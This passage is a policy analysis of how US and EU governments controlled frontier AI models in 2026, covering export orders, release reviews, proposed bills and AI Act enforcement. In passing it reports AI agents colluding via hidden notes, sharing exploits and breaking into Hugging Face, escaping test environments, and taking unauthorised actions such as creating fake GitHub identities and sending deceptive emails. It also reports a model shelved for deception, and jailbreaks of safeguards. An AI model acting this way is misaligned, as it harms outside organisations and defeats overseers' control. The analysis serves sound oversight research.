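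The technical protections could be worth more, because OpenAI wouldn't have to rely on the Pentagon to report a problem. If OpenAI's account is right, the company has more practical influence over its models in military use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That would be awkward for the Pentagon, which based its case on the danger of a supplier controlling how its model behaves. Officials may have worried more about which company had that control than about the control itself.

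### Did the penalty make other firms drop their restrictions?

Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The threat is plausible, since Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. But there is only weak evidence that the penalty led other developers to give up restrictions.

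Any developer that wanted the Pentagon's business already had a reason to agree before the ban, because Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" in all new AI contracts seven weeks earlier. He told Anthropic on 24 February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. If that was true, those companies had no such restrictions to drop. OpenAI must have negotiated at least part of its deal before the penalty took effect, although it may have known about the threat.

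OpenAI also advertised the limits it had kept and added another within days, and it was not penalized. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and its revenue grew between April and June, after Lin had suspended most of the measures. Other companies might therefore conclude that a developer can survive a refusal if it has good legal representation.

The penalty had a much clearer effect on Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the risks of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. These companies learned that relying on a supplier in conflict with the government is a commercial risk, and their caution could in time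 push developers to avoid such conflicts.

Fear may also have affected who was willing to speak. Employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, filed one of the supporting briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Neither company is listed under its own name, but both also had commercial reasons to stay out of a rival's lawsuit.

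The most important effect of the Pentagon's penalty would be hard to see, because a developer considering a restriction on military use might leave it out without outsiders knowing. Researchers could look for this by comparing developers' usage policies and government contracts before and after February 2026, but the export controls that the government imposed on two Anthropic models in June would make it difficult to isolate the penalty's effect.

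### Contract rules on "woke AI" and model outputs

Federal buyers have also used contracts to add demands. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not build partisan judgements into a model's answers, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these rules, the supplier must pay to remove the model.

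The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, followed in December 2025 with guidance that requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also ask suppliers for documents such as the usage policy and a model card, which summarises how a model works and how it performed in tests. Users must have a way to report bad outputs.

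In March 2026 the GSA proposed a contract clause that would have civilian agencies adopt the Pentagon's approach. Suppliers would have to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose and could not train models on government data.

The Pentagon argued in court that a supplier's power to shape a model's behaviour was a security risk, yet the government's purchasing rules require suppliers to use that power to make models neutral. Both policies shift discretion from developers to officials, who decide what counts as neutral and which suppliers to trust.

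The "woke AI" rules are still a useful precedent for safety. They show that the government can set conditions on how a model behaves, demand documents about it and make the supplier pay for violations. Officials could do the same for dangerous capabilities.

### Do any contracts require dangerous-capability tests or secure weights?

The purchasing rules and contract terms described here don't require a supplier to test its models for dangerous capabilities. A model card includes the results of such tests only if the developer ran them and chose to report them. Classified contracts could contain stricter terms.

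The Pentagon's own tests of Claude compare its answers with those of earlier models and people to find out whether it is secure and works well enough for military tasks. A model could pass these tests and still be able to give expert help to a terrorist. Some dangerous abilities are even a reason for a military customer to buy a model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, so a model that was better at hacking would have been more useful.

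Federal security requirements come closer to protecting model weights. Claude had to meet the highest cloud security standards for unclassified information before agencies could use it for sensitive work. Those standards are meant to protect government data, but they should also make it harder to steal a model stored on the same systems. They don't necessarily cover the developer's own servers, where a thief could find another copy of the model.

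The Pentagon already approves each new version of a model before using it, so it is in a good position to ask for more. It could make that approval depend on an independent test of the model without its safeguards, and on protection for every copy of the weights. It could also require suppliers to report any escape from a test environment, with financial penalties like those in Sichuan's cloud contract with Huawei. These terms would apply only to models the Pentagon buys, not to those a developer keeps for its own staff.

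## US government control over model releases in 2026

Pentagon contracts give the government influence only over the models it buys. In June 2026, the Trump administration also began deciding when other customers could use new models. It used an export order to force Anthropic to take two models offline, and two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers that officials had approved. Only one of the three models is known to have gained a better safeguard during this process, and that safeguard blocks a technique that Anthropic considers fairly harmless.

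### The order of 2 June

Anthropic's warning in April about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model set off the new policy, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That spring Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security. Trump was due to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand because he feared the policy would slow American companies in their race with China.

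Trump signed a milder version less than two weeks later, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. The main concession was cutting early access to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order, as published by the White House, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified cyber test. It doesn't provide for a similar test of whether a model can help with biological weapons or tends to escape human control.

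Trump also denied creating a licensing requirement. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory permit for developing or releasing AI models. That wording covers only one section, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. In June another Just Security essay had predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a basis in statute, but Commerce could at least cite a statute.

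### How an export rule removed a model from American users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved the release.

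Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

1. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.
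2. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.
3. Lutnick applied this rule to the use of a model. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Texas asked Fable a question, Anthropic would need a licence before Fable could answer.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it shut both models down for everyone.

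American citizens lost access even though serving them required no licence. The letter also restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been able to fix the problem. Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The legal basis was doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the code, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries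 such as China and Russia, but he restricted all foreigners. China's draft export rules, by contrast, exempt online access.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) still found the legal theory plausible on its face, and stronger than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He thought export law applied most clearly to model weights. But controlling the weights wouldn't have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

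An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. House members questioned this new use of export law in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

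### How dangerous was the Amazon finding?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

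The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, while the government has published no test results that support Sacks. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic dismissed a reasonable request. The company built a new safeguard in less than three weeks once it had to, so it could perhaps have offered one sooner.

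### What Anthropic changed before the models returned

The government first restored Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed it for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. This order makes sense if officials trusted the organisations more than they trusted Fable's safeguards, but by then network defenders had spent two weeks without one of their best tools.

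Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", according to the Fox Business article *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. "Diversion" here means a model or its abilities ending up with a foreign military or intelligence service. Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is the only public one of the center's findings. If the center already considered the old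 safeguards that strong, its tests gave little reason for the shutdown.

The new classifier probably made Fable slightly safer, but its effect on public safety is less clear. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests had shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who tried Amazon's technique might therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its safeguards also intervened.

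Anthropic's commitments to the government could matter more. It agreed to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to lend them technical staff during tests, and to report serious misuse quickly. Some of this continued work that had begun almost two years earlier. Commerce may reimpose the licence if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. But their exact terms are secret, and the letter includes no criteria for a new order and no right of appeal.

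Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks, or ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale could have prevented much of the argument in June, when the two sides had no agreed standard. But the companies drafting the scale sell or host the models it would be used to judge, so a government would want its own experts to check the scores.

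### How a request gains force after another firm's penalty

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. The company had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

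OpenAI said in its announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the model from defenders as well as ordinary users. OpenAI went along with it because it thought this was the quickest way to release the model widely.

A developer in OpenAI's position has to compare the cost of agreeing to a limited launch with the risk of refusing. Suppose a limited launch would cost it $100 million and a forced withdrawal would cost $800 million. Before 12 June, it might have put the chance of a forced withdrawal at 2%, which makes the expected loss from refusing $16 million, so refusing would have been cheaper. If Anthropic's experience raised that estimate to 25%, the expected loss would be $200 million, and agreeing would be cheaper even if officials never mentioned export controls.

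The timing supports this explanation only in part. OpenAI was already cooperating before Anthropic was penalized, perhaps because it wanted a good relationship with the government or saw real risks in the model. The penalty better explains why OpenAI accepted terms it publicly disliked than why it cooperated at all. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had also received a request before an order, which would have made the next request to any developer sound more serious.

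### Delay and improvement

On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. OpenAI had said it would continue testing during the preview, but neither side has published a list of any changes officials asked for.

| Model | Restriction | Time | Known improvement to safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Offline, then open to approved organisations | 14 days offline | None made public |
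| Fable 5 | Offline | 19 days | New classifier against one technique |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies at launch | 12 days until clearance | None made public |

A delay alone has a small and temporary effect. Suppose people would otherwise use Fable for a year and criminals would misuse it at a steady rate. Taking it offline for 19 days would prevent about 5% of the year's misuse. A better safeguard that stopped a tenth of misuse over the remaining 346 days would prevent about 9.5%, and the public could use the model throughout if the developer added the safeguard without a shutdown.

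Delaying a model's release is more useful if defenders use the time to repair their systems. That is a good argument for giving hospitals and power companies access first, as the GPT-5.6 preview could have done if they were among the approved companies. The export order instead took Mythos 5 away from defenders too for two weeks.

The reviews also seem to have concentrated on what customers might do with the models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, with internet access and without some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately loosened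 its controls, so ordinary customers wouldn't necessarily see such behaviour. But Washington had cleared both models, or was about to, and has never said whether its reviews had checked for such behaviour.

A customer list also couldn't have stopped what AI agents were doing inside OpenAI. The company's security researchers later traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up tasks. OpenAI was previewing GPT-5.6 to officials during part of this period.

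### The framework that the public can't read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for future releases. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies, which accepted it. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

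According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Developers may give officials a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials want it to be as close to final as possible. Several agencies share the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it.

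The framework would also limit employees' access during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would cover internal use, which most release rules miss. But the limit would come very late. If a company's engineers have used a model for five months before submitting an almost finished version, a restriction in the sixth month can't affect that earlier use. An earlier review would let officials see more of the risk but tell them less about the product customers eventually get, so a good system would need both an early and a late review.

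The framework does not cover open models, and officials wrote that nothing in it should restrict such models after release. A developer that plans to publish its weights can therefore skip the review, even though it cannot withdraw the model later. Some open-model companies are pleased to avoid the extra work. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

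The exclusion partly reflects the limits of a voluntary scheme. An American developer may join to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), but Chinese developers such as Moonshot don't have that motive. This doesn't explain why American open models are also exempt from review.

It is also unclear whether a developer may share a model with foreign governments during the review (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If sharing is not allowed, the British institute that recorded the 19 unauthorised actions could lose early access to the next American models.

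### Is early government access worth having?

The case for early access rests on a real weakness in the current system. Developers choose most of their own tests, even though they want to launch and can't see classified information about planned attacks. Government testers can compare models that rival companies wouldn't show each other, and can warn the owners of vulnerable networks before attackers get the models. The Just Security essay that quotes Hassett describes a government benchmark as a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but criticises the administration for not making the review binding.

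Two days before the export order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and new government power to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The secret federal benchmark covers only one of these four areas, cyberattacks.

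Early access doesn't guarantee a good decision, however. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the Amazon report still surprised officials. This was partly unavoidable because no tester finds every jailbreak, but officials could have agreed with Anthropic beforehand on how serious a new finding would have to be before they withdrew the model. CEPA, a Washington research centre, points out that officials disabled the model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, even though they had already cleared it.

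### Secrecy and favouritism

With no published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. After the June export order, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that nobody could know whether the government had acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company it disliked. There was reason to suspect the second motive, since the administration was fighting Anthropic in court and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

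The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken the theory that officials were only punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI had much better relations with the White House. But officials treated Anthropic more harshly. It got an order with a threat of prosecution and had to withdraw a model people were already using, while OpenAI got a request and kept about 20 customers. If Anthropic refused to cooperate, as alleged, that could justify the difference.

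Commercial favouritism may be a greater danger than open retaliation. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Even officials with no such interest could favour large companies by accident. Only a handful of developers attended the August briefing, and smaller companies that want to meet the standard can't read it. Approved customers also gain a few weeks' advantage over their rivals. This doesn't prove that anyone has received a favour, but secrecy would make one hard to detect.

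The government has good reason to keep some parts of a test secret. If it published the exact questions, developers could train on them, and attackers might learn which systems it considers most at risk. It could still publish the types of danger it tests for, the deadline for a decision, how it chooses trusted partners and a company's right to appeal. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions, a standard that applies to the government's judgements as much as to the developers'.

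### Three bills in Congress

Rozenshtein, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all want Congress to replace these improvised controls with a law. The Center would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to reverse the decision. According to Spencer Fane, five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August after the Anthropic shutdown and the escape of OpenAI's agents drew their attention.

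By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a formal licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan mainly objects to the role of the security agencies and told Nolan's newsletter that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Commerce is a civilian department, but it wrote the letter that removed Fable, so moving oversight there would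 help only if the law limited the department's powers and required it to explain its decisions.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to regulate AI companies' internal use of their models. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn about a model long before its launch. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. How much the other two bills would affect internal use depends on whether the regulator's evaluations start before a company is ready to sell a model.

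Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic went from its first Mythos announcement to Mythos 5 in about two months, so developers could produce several generations of models before the evaluators start work. This is a reason to give the government a narrow emergency power until then, with an expiry date and judicial review.

### The model that OpenAI held back itself

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, reportedly because of its own test results rather than a government order. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

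In June the government delayed the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI considered ready, and no changes to the model are known. In September, by contrast, OpenAI itself rejected a model after a failed test, and it released a different one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The federal benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a deceptive model with ordinary hacking skills might have passed it.

OpenAI may not have acted entirely freely. It knew that officials would probably see the model, and after the Hugging Face incident another failure would have been damaging. Similar pressure may have affected Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model. Political pressure may lead companies to hold themselves to higher standards, and if so, the government deserves some of the credit. But the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depended on tests that OpenAI designed and ran, and a company with lower standards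 could have launched the same model.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Any further work would go to a small team in contact with the agency. Both companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

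This request went further than the one about GPT-5.6, because it concerned research inside the companies rather than the sale of a finished product. The framework for model releases gave the NSA no obvious power to demand such a pause.

The companies answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They may have refused one, still been negotiating, or stopped some work without saying so.

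The measures the companies announced limit who can see the findings and what the models will help with, so they address the danger more directly than the delay to GPT-5.6 did. It is unclear how much of this the companies would have done anyway. They had reported the weaknesses before the request became public, which suggests they already took the risk seriously. But they also have a reason to keep the NSA satisfied, because its director decides which of their next models count as covered frontier models.

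## The European Union's AI Act and its public money for AI

The European Union publishes its requirements for AI developers, whereas the Trump administration keeps its release framework secret. The EU's AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that for the first year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate or fine anyone for breaching these duties. The first serious test of its new powers concerns the AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. The outcome may depend on whether the law covers a model that its developer is still testing.

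### Which models the law covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the legal definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, such a risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, public safety, fundamental rights or society, and can spread widely. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers risky.

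The compute threshold for the EU's strictest duties is a tenth of the limit in China's draft export rules. A model that took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be above the EU threshold but well below the Chinese limit. The EU duties apply wherever the developer is based, as long as it offers the model in the EU.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. This can happen during training, so European officials may know which company to ask about an unreleased model. The developer then has four main duties, which RGPD's *Article 55* and Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* set out:

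- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The developer does not need official approval before launching a model.

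### How the code of practice turns duties into procedures

The law doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how many days it has to report an incident. Much of this detail is in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

1. It writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and says which levels would be unacceptable.
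2. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more staff get access.
3. Before launch, it fully assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.
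4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report that explains the decision, normally before the launch.
6. It monitors the model after launch and updates the assessment when something important changes.

The developer must also protect the model's weights against thieves, including its own employees, unless it publishes them. The code sets these deadlines for a first report after the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident:

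| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Unlike the test for China's filing system, the code doesn't let good results on defamation make up for bad ones on biological weapons. Its main weakness is that each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could get the same alarming result and reach different decisions, and the AI Office would have to show that one of them was unreasonable.

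OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a company that doesn't follow an approved code or a European standard must show that it complies by other adequate means. Under *Article 101*, the Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

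The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but barely changed these duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The legislators noted that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption of compliance. A developer that signs the code and formally follows it can therefore still face an investigation.

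### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. Officials can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model, and for the ability to change the model's state while they work with it. Their access can match or exceed that of the developer's employees.

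The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of how officials use the model. This makes it harder for the company to learn which questions officials ask and train the model to answer them well. Outside experts can carry out the tests, but the Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act.

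The July amendment also allows the AI Office to enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. But this power applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. It also covers only premises in the EU, while most of the leading models come from laboratories in the United States.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is the turnover:

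maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

The two amounts are equal when *T* is €500 million, and above that the percentage applies.

| Turnover in the previous year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

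For a company with annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is about 11 days of turnover. This cap is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of current sales for a company that is growing quickly. A developer whose turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion could pay at most €300 million, or less than four days of its current sales. A small start-up could lose a much larger share of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

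For a large developer, losing access to the European market can be a stronger threat than a fine. Suppose a developer with €10 billion in turnover could earn an extra €200 million by skipping a month of safety tests. If it sees a 20% chance of the maximum fine, €300 million, its expected loss is €60 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. If the Commission would also take the model off the market for six months, costing €1 billion in sales, the expected loss rises to €260 million, which is more than the developer would gain by skipping the tests.

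### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

After agents at the two companies hacked outside organisations, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but didn't name the providers.

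Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. This question is directly relevant to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither China's filing system nor the 2026 American reviews are known to have included it.

On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself (European Commission). The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

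On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. No investigation had opened by 6 December. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU.

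More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its breach in July. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the Commission's powers began only in August and gathering evidence for a fair inquiry takes time. But the US government had acted against Anthropic within a day, and a developer can release a new model before the Commission has finished reading its answers.

### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

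Both breaches happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer releases it or puts it into service. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces this clause and a separate exemption for models made solely for scientific research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. The legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

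On this reading, a company could test an unreleased model so carelessly that it broke into a hospital's network, and still not breach the AI Act. Laws on hacking and civil liability might apply once the damage was done, but they don't require good containment beforehand.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 tells developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. It could add that once a model is on the market, its developer must also answer for how it handled risks during development. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

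The facts of the OpenAI case may also help the Commission. The Next Web reported that one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which the US government cleared for a broad launch on 8 July. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it attacked Hugging Face, an exemption for activity before release would be hard to apply. The exemption might still cover OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model in the same incident.

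A third argument, made by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is that the Act begins to apply when a company deploys a system to its own staff, while training and experiments before that remain exempt. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports part of this view, because its exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. But the Act defines putting a system into service for a company's own use as use "in the Union", so an American developer could argue that the Act does not cover internal use by its engineers in San Francisco.

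The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned tests of a system's intended purpose, so it is a poor fit for an accident in which an agent attacks real companies.

The exemption therefore seems to protect a company best when it is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, which is also where a dangerous model may first escape. The Commission has a better case over models already on the market. Timing is another problem, because OpenAI's breach came before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August. The duties already applied at the time of the breach, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). But OpenAI could argue that it shouldn't be fined for conduct that predates the power to fine. Misleading answers to the October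 requests, or containment that is still weak, would be easier to punish.

### Gigafactories and public support for Mistral

The EU and its member states also fund the AI industry they regulate. In February 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The gigafactories are meant to let European companies and researchers train very large models without depending on American cloud providers.

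National governments support individual developers. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has invested in Mistral, and in January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models. Like the Chinese state, the French state is therefore both an investor in an AI developer and its customer.

A gigafactory could give officials a way to influence AI development during training. Its operator knows how much computing power a developer is using and could pause a training run until the developer had passed a test. The contract for computing time could also require strong containment and protection of the weights. These terms would matter most for work that the research exemption may exclude from the Act, and for models below the 10²⁵ threshold.

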